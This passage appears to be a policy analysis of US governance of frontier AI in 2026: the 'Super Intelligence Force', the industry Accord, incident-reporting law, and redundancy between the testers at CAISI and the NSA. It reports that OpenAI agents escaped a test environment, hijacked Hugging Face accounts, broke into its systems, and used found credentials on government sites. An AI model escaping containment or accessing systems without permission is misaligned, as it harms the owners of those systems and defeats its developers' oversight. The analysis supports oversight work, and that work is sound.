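The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Gold reported that this started a 120-day period for the force's work, ending on 12 February 2027. The charter reportedly asks for a report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of overregulation. It lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza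 Rice are "external participants".

Trump does not appear to have published an executive order or memorandum establishing the force. The White House told the Associated Press in November that he had formally established it, which may refer only to the announcement and the charter. A president can ask his officials to meet without signing anything, so the force is probably lawful. But a charter adopted by its members can't amend an executive order. So the NSA director still decides which models are covered under the June order, and the Treasury secretary is still responsible for the clearinghouse. Trump could tell both of them to defer to Clayton, but developers would have no public text to check.

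An order would not have funded the force either. Congress has long barred agencies from pooling funds to run an interagency group without statutory approval, so the force will probably depend on staff who stay on their own agencies' payrolls.

The label "external participants" may have a legal purpose. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a group that advises the president generally has to open its meetings and papers to the public unless all its members are federal officials. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders at its meetings did not count as members unless they had a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice have neither, the force can probably meet in private.

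### The order on terminology

Executive Order 14434 is easy to confuse with the task force because both use the term "super intelligence". Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), on 29 September, five days before he announced the force. The order's instruction on vocabulary gave CAISI its latest name. The instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

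The order also asked for a draft legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. It is unclear whether officials delivered one.

The definition could matter much more than the new name. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, while the order applies the term to AI in general. Nearly seven weeks after Trump signed it, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) still had to explain that super intelligence was what people commonly call AI. The broad usage does little harm in a press release, but if Congress put the term into a statute, the definition would determine which companies had duties under the law. A definition that covered all AI would include spam filters, and one limited to systems beyond human ability might exclude most of the models that CAISI has tested.

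### The leaders' portfolios

Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. He had been director of national intelligence for two months when Trump announced the force, and he has no background in the technology industry, Khaleej Times noted. Trump's June memorandum on national security had already given the intelligence director and the Defense Department until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI.

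Trump gave the vice chairs portfolios that only partly match their own agencies' work.

| Official | Other post | Portfolio in the force | Who already had the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence | Overall coordination; the Accord, with Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director for cybersecurity policy; OSTP for science and technology policy |
| Emil Michael | Undersecretary of defense for research and engineering | Incident reporting; relations with developers | CISA, CAISI and the NSA for reports; CAISI as industry's main contact |
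| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement; consumer protection | Justice Department for prosecutions; his own commission for consumer protection |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure; the workforce | CISA and the agencies for each sector; his own office for federal staff |

Ferguson's portfolio fits best because his commission already protects consumers. But he has no authority over the federal prosecutors who would handle cases of AI-assisted hacking.

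Michael's role is harder to fit into existing arrangements. CAISI already claims to be developers' main contact. The NSA's AI Security Center also has to work with developers, and it is part of Michael's department but does not report to his research office. Michael was Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, so he has plenty of experience with technology companies. But the Pentagon had dropped Anthropic after a dispute over autonomous weapons, so Anthropic may find it awkward to discuss its models' failures with a Pentagon official.

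The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will carry out the risk study that the force commissioned. CAISI already tests models for two of the study's three subjects, cybersecurity and biosecurity. The council could still contribute by comparing the risks and recommending which agency should handle each one, since CAISI can't assign work to other departments. It would need CAISI's unpublished results to do this well, and it is unclear from public accounts of the study whether it will get them.

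### Critical infrastructure without CISA

Kupor's infrastructure portfolio is the oddest of the four. He was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules and runs benefits for federal employees, and neither job involved protecting power stations or hospitals.

The force also has a very broad scope, reportedly examining risks to financial services, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. Treasury already works with banks on these risks, the Energy Department with power companies, and the Environmental Protection Agency with water utilities. CISA coordinates among such agencies and has its own contacts with the companies and local authorities that run the infrastructure.

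Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on 2 November that CISA was nevertheless missing from public discussion of the force a month after Trump announced it. Experts told him that without CISA, the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security. This seems right, because a water utility that suspects an AI-assisted attack is much more likely to know someone at CISA than at the personnel office. It also may not want to explain its control systems to a new group during an emergency.

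CISA had lost influence well before October. Two sources told Axios that in May the agency had a "backseat role" in the response to models such as Mythos (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Cairncross's office led the early calls with companies, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, took part. An industry source said cuts and uncertainty at the agency had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with.

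After the June order, Andersen insisted that CISA was ready for a leading role, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By then more than a thousand people had left the agency, including experts on AI security. The Brennan Center reported that the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The agency had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office.

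Those losses might explain why the White House looked elsewhere for someone to lead on infrastructure, but not why it chose the personnel office, which has no comparable staff. Kupor could be most useful in the other half of his portfolio. If he helped CISA hire security specialists faster, and the budget office let the agency pay for them, he would do more for infrastructure than he could by calling utilities himself.

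CISA published the guidance on AI incidents with CAISI and the NSA the day after the force's first meeting, so its absence from the force's public accounts does not mean it has stopped working on AI. It also signed the statement on cryptography in December, and its parent department, Homeland Security, is among the agencies the force is supposed to coordinate with. Trump seems to have left most of the work with CISA while giving another official responsibility for the subject.

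This arrangement could cause confusion over unfinished work. In 2025 the White House ordered the creation of a body for companies and agencies to share information about AI security. Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it in February 2026 and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Kupor now covers infrastructure, Michael covers reports from developers, and CISA was already in the talks, so each could reasonably expect one of the others to finish setting up the body.

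The force might still fill one gap left when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required the agencies for each sector to assess AI risks to infrastructure every year. The force's report is due to cover many of the same risks. But it is a single report, and the risks will change as new models come out, so some agency would have to repeat the work.

### Instructions to companies

The force began acting before it had a charter. By 13 October its leaders had told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The directive followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

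The leaders warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force can't punish anyone for either, so it would have to persuade an agency with legal powers to act, such as Ferguson's commission or Commerce's export-control bureau. After the Fable episode, companies have reason to take that possibility seriously.

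At its first meeting two days later, the force discussed the Accord, a one-page document that Trump had signed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September. It did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported. In the Accord, the companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an audit by an outside firm and a review by each company's board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the promises "morally binding", so he was not claiming that a court could enforce them.

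The Accord's signatories only partly overlap with the companies that test with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Accord. The officials in charge of one arrangement may therefore know little about the safety work of a company that takes part only in the other.

Clayton and Cairncross were to run the working group on the Accord. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), Clayton said the day after the first meeting that the force had set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the promises. Within weeks, Trump replaced Cairncross as National Cyber Director with Kirsten Davies. It is unclear whether she also replaced him in the working group. An executive order would normally have given the job to the office, so the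 next director would have inherited it.

The six companies agreed to deadlines for their promises on 3 December, when their representatives met members of the force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. Each will also announce a process for controls that keep models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and an independent committee of each board is to meet to review compliance.

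*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that said the meeting added heft to the agreement. It added a little, because anyone can now ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies only "will aim" to have their board committees meet on time, which is much weaker than the "shall" of an executive order.

The order of the deadlines is also a problem. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with standards somebody else wrote. Under this schedule, the AI companies hire their auditors a month before they have to finish their own minimum standards. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no fixed date for completing an audit and no penalty for missing a deadline. None of the announced dates is for giving an audit to the government. CAISI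 could check an auditor's findings against its own tests only if the company or the force shared those findings.

Ferguson may have some leverage here because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public claim as a deceptive practice. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might face a case. The commission would find it much harder to act against a company that hired an auditor but gave it too little access, because the Accord seems to leave audit details to the companies.

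Clayton may let the industry supervise itself more formally. The companies could set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, an article on proposals by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations. Clayton knows this model from the SEC, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers that can fine or expel its members. These penalties are effective because a statute requires most brokers to join and the SEC reviews the body's rules. If membership were voluntary for AI companies, an expelled company could keep selling its models.

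### A referee or another layer

The agencies need somebody to settle their disputes. Bessent and Cairncross clashed over how to handle Anthropic in June, and White House officials cited poor coordination with Commerce as the reason for their plan to move CAISI's leaders. The June order gives three agencies the same duty to build tests without naming one to decide when they disagree. A group that reports directly to the president and his chief of staff could settle these disputes quickly. Clayton might also be a more acceptable referee than Bessent, Cairncross or Lutnick, since he took no reported part in their earlier disputes.

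The force could ask Trump to make several useful changes without a new statute, such as ordering the NSA and CAISI to share test results, giving developers a single office to call, or assigning an agency to test for loss of control. Each would need only a short instruction, and the agencies already have most of the necessary powers.

The objection is that the government already had coordinators in the National Cyber Director, OSTP and, for testing, the TRAINS Taskforce that CAISI chairs. The new force has replaced none of them. A developer might now have to deal with CAISI, the NSA, the officials who run the August testing scheme, Michael, and the working group on the Accord. Faisal reports that the force will communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That would simplify matters for the companies but would not reduce the number of officials who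 want information from them.

Some of the government's high-level work on AI still happens outside the force. In November, Bessent described plans for American and Chinese officials to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, VOA reported. Treasury does not lead the force, and CAISI has more experience with test methods than Treasury or the force. Someone has to make sure that Bessent doesn't offer China a method that the NSA wants to keep secret. As intelligence director, Clayton is well placed to do this, and he may not need a task force for it.

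The force's purpose could also affect how it settles disputes. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had insisted the force ensure American primacy in AI, and that "the risk of not being first is high". An agency that wants to delay a release for more testing may therefore start at a disadvantage. Clayton argues that being first would also make the risks easier to deal with. That could be true of threats from foreign governments, but less so of a model that escapes its developer's control, because the leading developer would face that danger first.

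The evidence so far slightly favours the critics. Almost all of the force's announcements by early December concerned what companies should do, and none changed which agency does what. On 3 December it repeated an assessment of the cryptography flaws, but the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office had already agreed on that assessment and published it the day before. Clayton may have settled disagreements in private. CAISI's staff reportedly began answering to a White House office that autumn, but it is not clear that the force played any part in this.

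House Democrat Lori Trahan told CNN that the force was not a durable strategy with congressional authorisation, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. Even if Clayton did the job well, Trump or the next president could dissolve the force as easily as Trump announced it. Any lasting division of the work would have to come from Congress, and Democrats will control the House by the time the force's report is due in February.

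## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

When the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October 2026 to report rogue behaviour by their models, federal law still left that choice mostly to the companies. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents had already showed this gap in the law. In July, agents under test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face told law enforcement within days. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI found the visits in a review of past activity and told the government agencies. No federal statute seems to have required either company to report these incidents.

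### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The agents escaped around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the think tank IAPS.

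Hugging Face stopped the attack but didn't know who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions a report to "law enforcement agencies" without naming them. The FBI is the most likely recipient, because it investigates computer crime. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

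It is also unclear when OpenAI first told a federal agency about the incident. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask what rules OpenAI has for reporting such incidents to the government, and whether it followed them. CAISI may have heard early because it has a testing agreement with OpenAI, but the agreement is voluntary.

Hugging Face benefited little during the attack from the June order's plan to help infrastructure operators get capable models. When its staff tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safety filters blocked part of the work, and the staff had to use an open-weight model instead. OpenAI itself gave Hugging Face access to its models without those filters, but only afterwards.

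Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on the company's own technical report, that OpenAI had missed several warning signs before the break-in. After its agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the affected software, about a flaw the agents had exploited. Companies have an established habit of reporting flaws to software makers but no comparable habit of reporting strange behavior by their own agents.

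An independent researcher later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He thought catching this in May could have prevented the July attack. He may be right, but a reporting duty alone would not have helped, because OpenAI had not noticed the probing.

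### The visits to government websites

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and public data from the Census Bureau. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that the company found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials or seen nonpublic information on the SEC sites. But one agent used login details it found online to reach the Census data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which cites the New York Times. Researchers at Transluce, an AI security organisation, found that an agent had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights website. OpenAI was still investigating that case.

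The company said it had notified the agencies "in recent weeks". Metz, Stone and Bleiberg reported in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that it had notified dozens of organisations in all. It did so if its software might have bypassed a site's security controls or made the site harder to use, or if a misaligned model might have harmed the site in some other way. These criteria are sensible, but OpenAI also decided which cases met them. It expected the review to take months and prioritised the most severe cases.

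OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health statistics site on 18 June, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, 12 weeks later. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that Transluce also found suspicious activity on the sites of the US Justice Department and five states, though the researchers could not firmly link all of it to OpenAI.

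The SEC said it knew of no unauthorised access to nonpublic information, Commerce said the Census data was public, and the Education Department said it had found no effect on its systems. Federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents, but an agency that thinks no incident occurred has nothing to report. All three could therefore reasonably dismiss the visits to their own systems, and CISA, which protects all their networks, would never learn that the same company's AI agents had visited all of them. OpenAI could see that pattern, and Transluce could see part of it.

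### Who had to report what

The strongest federal reporting duty was not yet in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its requirements depend on a rule that CISA has to write. The agency published a proposal in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025, then missed targets in May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected effective date.

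CISA's proposed cyber incident reporting rule would probably cover large AI developers. It would apply to companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, that are too big to count as small businesses or that meet other criteria for their sector. CISA estimated that about 316,000 entities would qualify, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). OpenAI would almost certainly be one of them. Hugging Face is much smaller, so its status is less certain. Both answers could change because the draft of the final rule is not public, according to Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

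A proposal would give a covered company 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, starting when the company reasonably believes one has happened. CISA could also subpoena a company, and companies would have to keep records of reported incidents for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Those powers would be useful after an AI incident because the best evidence is usually in the developer's logs.

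But Congress wrote the law with victims in mind, so a company has to report an incident that it experiences on its own systems. Hugging Face lost control of some internal datasets and credentials in July, so it might have had to report if it was covered and the loss was "substantial". OpenAI's lawyers would surely have argued that its own test had gone wrong and that the incident was Hugging Face's to report, although the agents also exploited flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, which weakens that argument. If the argument had succeeded, Hugging Face might have been the only company required to report, even though it didn't know who had attacked it.

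Other federal reporting duties are narrower. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists a 72-hour deadline for defence contractors to report to the Department of War and a four-day deadline for publicly traded companies to report to the SEC. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was publicly traded in July. The contractor rule protects defence information, and public accounts of the break-in do not mention any.

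California, Illinois and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI, but Covino and colleagues think the July break-in fell below the reporting thresholds in all three. Even for a reportable incident, the laws require little more than a summary. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, WXXI News reported.

The June order added no reporting duty. Its voluntary scheme covers models a developer plans to release, but the July incident happened during an internal test. IAPS's memo recommends extending the scheme to models a company uses only internally, which would at least give the government a reason to ask how the company contains them.

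The table sets out the main events and the duties that applied to each.

| Date | Event | Who heard about it | Duty to tell a US agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2026 | Agents hijack two Hugging Face accounts | The public, in part, in August; an outside researcher found more | None |
| 18 June | Agents enter an Australian health statistics site | Australia, on 10 September | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Law enforcement, by 16 July | None in force |
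| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public | No federal duty; probably none under state law |
| Summer | Agents use or probe US government sites | The agencies, shortly before 25 September | None for OpenAI; civilian agencies must report anything that counts as a cyber incident |
| By 13 October | Super Intelligence Force tells companies to report rogue behaviour | The force | Instruction only, with no penalty of its own |
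| 16 October | CAISI, NSA and CISA publish incident practices | Any of the three, if a company reports | Voluntary, apart from existing law |
| Early 2027 (expected) | CISA's rule takes effect | CISA | Compulsory for covered companies |

If the Hugging Face break-in happened again in mid-2027, OpenAI might have to report it to CISA. It could also choose to tell the FBI, CAISI and the NSA, and it would be under political pressure to tell the force. CISA's rule would partly reduce this overlap by accepting a report already made to another federal agency under an information-sharing agreement. But this exception covers only required reports, and most of the reports in this case would be voluntary.

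Strange behaviour that does not compromise a computer system would still go unreported. For example, OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI did not disclose this until outside researchers published their findings, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The posts may have done little damage, but they were evidence that agents under test were writing to the open internet, which other developers would have wanted to know.

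CISA would also need enough people to read the reports. It has started to replace some of the staff it lost in 2025, and the White House said in November that the agency had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences*. But few of the new staff are likely to be experts on why an AI agent ignores its limits.

### Who acted afterwards

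A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that the break-in did not prompt it. The commission could still bring a deception case over the incident if, for example, a developer had claimed that its tests were secure when its staff knew they were not.

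Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, arguing that some of what the company had disclosed could be considered a federal crime (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the break-in that week, according to Axios. Senators can hold hearings and draw attention to missing information, but they can't prosecute anyone.

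The Justice Department can prosecute crimes committed with AI, and section 4 of the June order directed the attorney general to prioritize such cases. The White House's published text covers anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer illegally, and lists laws on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. The section's title refers to "criminal actors", and its wording fits a person who uses an AI model as a tool but fits OpenAI poorly. The main hacking statute generally requires intentional access, so prosecutors would have to prove that someone at the company meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. An executive order can't remove that requirement. The department seems not to have announced a case against OpenAI by early December.

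If nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, it may have been a serious failure but not a crime. The legal inquiries could all end without action and without helping other developers learn how to prevent a similar break-in.

### Who learns the technical lessons

Legal investigators ask whether a company broke a rule and who was responsible, while technical investigators ask why the controls failed and what everyone else should change. Both need the same logs and witnesses, but a legal investigation can make witnesses more guarded. An engineer who might face a lawsuit will talk to a lawyer before admitting that she ignored an alert, which may be the most useful fact in the case.

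In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board works out why a plane crashed and recommends changes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, enforces the rules. Several agencies could investigate wrongdoing in AI incidents, but none is clearly assigned to find the technical causes.

OpenAI did much of this work itself. Its technical report of 26 August was fairly candid about the signals the company had missed. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). These outsiders are capable, and the public knows far more because of their work.

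According to Blumenthal's letter, which cites the New York Times, OpenAI set the terms of the audit by METR and Redwood, provided data on only one week of the operation and limited other access. The one-week limit is serious because the agents had been probing Hugging Face since May, so METR and Redwood could describe the July attack well and still miss how it developed.

The Record reported that OpenAI and Hugging Face initially described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. Such differences are common early in an investigation, and later work may have resolved this one, but no public body was responsible for comparing the two accounts.

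Outside researchers filled some of the gaps by searching public websites for traces the agents had left. This worked surprisingly well, but it can't show what happened inside OpenAI's network. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the break-in on its incident monitor as *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The entry is a short AI-generated summary, useful for counting incidents but not for explaining them.

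CISA uses incident reports to spot related attacks and warn likely targets. On 9 November it introduced a more detailed reporting form, which includes a question about whether an incident involved hacking techniques or an insider. The July break-in arguably involved both, since OpenAI's own agents attacked from within the company's network. CAISI has staff who could work out why the agents did this, but it can't demand a company's logs. White House officials had also reportedly halted its public assessments of models.

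Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts, reviewed major cyber incidents and wrote a critical report on a 2023 break-in at Microsoft. The board could not compel evidence, so it also depended on companies' cooperation. The department dismissed its members in January 2025. A similar board with subpoena power and CAISI's evaluators would come close to what the Hugging Face case needed.

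### The planned protocol and a possible duty

The Super Intelligence Force plans a reporting protocol for companies, with Emil Michael of the Pentagon in charge. Covino and colleagues recommend that any such protocol specify what a report must contain, who receives it and by when. OpenAI promised in September to publish its own framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. If each developer writes its own framework, officials will find it hard to compare the reports.

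The Pentagon buys AI models, so a developer that reported to Michael would be describing its failures to a possible customer. Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the force, so a company under investigation by his agency, the Federal Trade Commission, will reasonably ask who else can read its reports to Michael. The protocol could limit that risk by keeping reports away from enforcement staff, but Congress would have to pass a law to make that protection reliable.

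The force's charter also proposes considering a legal duty to report, which would need a new statute. Accounts of the charter differ on whether failed attempts to bypass safeguards would count. Hindustan Times lists security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, while UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, relaying the Wall Street Journal and Politico, refers to cases in which someone bypassed safeguards. People constantly try to talk chatbots out of their safeguards, so a duty to report every attempt would make the serious cases hard to find. A duty to report successful bypasses that gave someone a dangerous ability would be much more manageable.

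Neither version clearly covers a model that escapes its operator's control. OpenAI itself had reduced the models' safeguards in July, so nobody needed to bypass them. OpenAI could also argue again that Hugging Face was responsible for reporting the hacking incident. Congress could avoid that argument by requiring a developer to report whenever its model gains access to a system without permission, whoever owns the system.

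According to UA.News, the force may also consider automated alerts. Such alerts could reach the government before a company's lawyers finish discussing whether to report an incident, but they would depend on the developer's own monitoring. In July, OpenAI took about nine days to find evidence that its agents had escaped.

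## One lead agency or several

Several agencies might hear about an AI incident, but none is clearly responsible for finding out why it happened. Scholars have disagreed since the 1960s about whether to put one agency in charge, because a second agency can catch the first one's mistakes but can also give it an excuse to do less. For frontier AI, the better choice depends partly on how often two teams of testers miss the same danger, which officials could measure.

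### The case for a second tester

The political scientist Martin Landau began his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with a flight on an airliner that had rudder trouble. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the plane to compensate. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy, and he defended redundancy in government too.

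In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he also wrote that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. If the NSA were the only tester and found a model harmless, nobody would have a second result to check that finding against.

Landau especially criticized managers who fix a procedure before they understand the problem. He granted that they might do it to save money and keep control, but thought they wouldn't really save money. His criticism applies well to AI testing, where nobody has a settled way to measure what a model can do. Choosing a single tester now would also mean choosing a single method.

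In Freeman and Rossi's example from offshore drilling, a Coast Guard inspection of a rig might reveal a safety problem even if the agency that regulates drilling fails to enforce its standards. They add that Congress can learn about one agency's failures from another without investigating everything itself. But this works only if the second agency can report its findings to Congress. The reported halt to CAISI's public assessments therefore removed much of the value of having a second tester.

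The comparison with an airliner is imperfect because officials may change how hard they work when they know another agency has the same job, while a plane's backup controls work the same way whether or not the main ones do.

### How a second agency can make things worse

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) uses game theory to model a political leader's decision about how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies can then choose their own policies or levels of effort, and their goals may differ from the leader's.

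He found that having several agencies can help a leader when none of them shares the leader's goals. It helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants, and may then work worse than having a single agency, because each has a reason to leave demanding work to another. For example, CAISI might skip a difficult hacking test of an AI model because the NSA has better equipment, while the NSA assumes that CAISI ran the test months earlier.

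Ting also found that a leader may not need a second agency if he can take the job away from the first. A president can do this by executive order, as Trump did in 2025 and 2026. But he first has to know that the agency is failing, and if its tests are classified, he may hear about their quality only from the agency itself.

These results come from a mathematical model, so they show that adding a second agency can do harm, but not how often it does. They are still a good reason to check how much effort each agency makes before treating two agencies as a safeguard.

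Freeman and Rossi cite a 2006 article by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen, *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, for the argument that overlap can create useful competition between agencies. However, competition does little for a task that no agency wants, and a later chapter by Gersen helps explain why such tasks exist.

Evidence is mixed for the common assumption that agencies always try to expand, according to *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011). The Environmental Protection Agency once insisted that it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration said the same about tobacco for many years before it changed its mind. An agency may turn down work because the subject is controversial or to avoid conflict with other agencies.

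Testing for loss of control could be an example of this, since a centre as small as CAISI has good reason not to volunteer for more work. Adding another agency with a general interest in AI would not help much unless someone explicitly assigned it this testing.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team of testers would miss a model's dangerous capability 20 percent of the time. A second team is equally good and uses different tests, so its mistakes are independent of the first team's. If the government acts when either team raises an alarm, it misses the capability only when both teams do, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

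Now suppose the two teams use the same benchmark. If it contains no question that would reveal the capability, both teams miss it. If all their mistakes come from the benchmark, they both miss the capability 20 percent of the time, which is as often as one team would alone.

If the teams share only some of their weaknesses, the chance that both miss the capability falls in between. Suppose a flaw in the benchmark makes both teams miss it 10 percent of the time, and each team independently misses it in about 11 percent of the remaining cases. Each team still misses the capability 20 percent of the time overall, but both miss it in about 11 percent of all cases.

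Each team might also be less careful because it relies on the other. If each then misses the capability half the time, both miss it 25 percent of the time, even if their mistakes are independent. One careful team would do better. The teams would have to become much less careful for this to happen, though, because two independent teams remain better than one careful team until each misses about 45 percent of the time.

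Under the June 2026 order, only the NSA director can designate a model, so a capability that CAISI finds and the NSA misses affects the designation only if the director hears about it and believes it. If that happens half the time, a capability examined by two careful, independent teams escapes designation 12 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if either team's finding were enough.

| Arrangement | How often each team misses the capability | How often the government misses it |
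|---|---|---|
| One team | 20% | 20% |
| Two independent teams | 20% | 4% |
| Two teams, with half of each team's misses caused by a shared benchmark | 20% | About 11% |
| Two teams, with all misses caused by a shared benchmark | 20% | 20% |
| Two independent teams that have both relaxed | 50% | 25% |
| Two independent teams, but half of CAISI's findings never influence the NSA | 20% | 12% |

Adding a second team also increases false alarms, which is the best argument developers have against it. If each team independently flags 10 percent of harmless models, and either flag leads to a review, 19 percent of harmless models face an unnecessary review.

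### Which case fits the NSA and CAISI

Officials with access to both agencies' results could check whether the CAISI and NSA teams tend to miss the same dangerous capabilities. They could give both teams the same models, whose dangerous capabilities the officials already knew, and compare what each team missed. If CAISI missed 20 percent of all the capabilities and about 20 percent of those the NSA missed, the teams' mistakes would look independent. If CAISI instead missed 70 percent of those the NSA missed, the teams would probably share a blind spot.

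The exercise would have to cover a fairly large number of models. If the NSA missed only five capabilities, CAISI's record on those five would prove very little.

To tell whether one agency does less once another starts testing, the officials would need to know how much work each team does on a model before and after that point. They could compare the hours spent and the numbers of tests and attempts to get around the safeguards. If CAISI dropped its hardest hacking tests soon after the August 2026 scheme began, that would be evidence that it was leaving them to the NSA. But it might also drop them for lack of money, so the officials would have to ask its staff why they stopped.

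The third check is whether findings reach the person who can act on them. It requires only a list of CAISI's serious findings and the date the NSA received each one.

The public evidence on whether the NSA and CAISI would make the same mistakes is mixed. The NSA knows how foreign governments attack computers, and CAISI has worked with developers since 2024. These different strengths should make some of their mistakes independent. But NIST advises on the design of the NSA's benchmarking process, and evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's tests, so both agencies could end up using the same questions and methods.

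Neither agency seems to have published the figures that would settle the matter. GAO or an inspector general with the right clearances could make the comparison and publish the conclusion without revealing the tests.

### Merging agencies or making them consult

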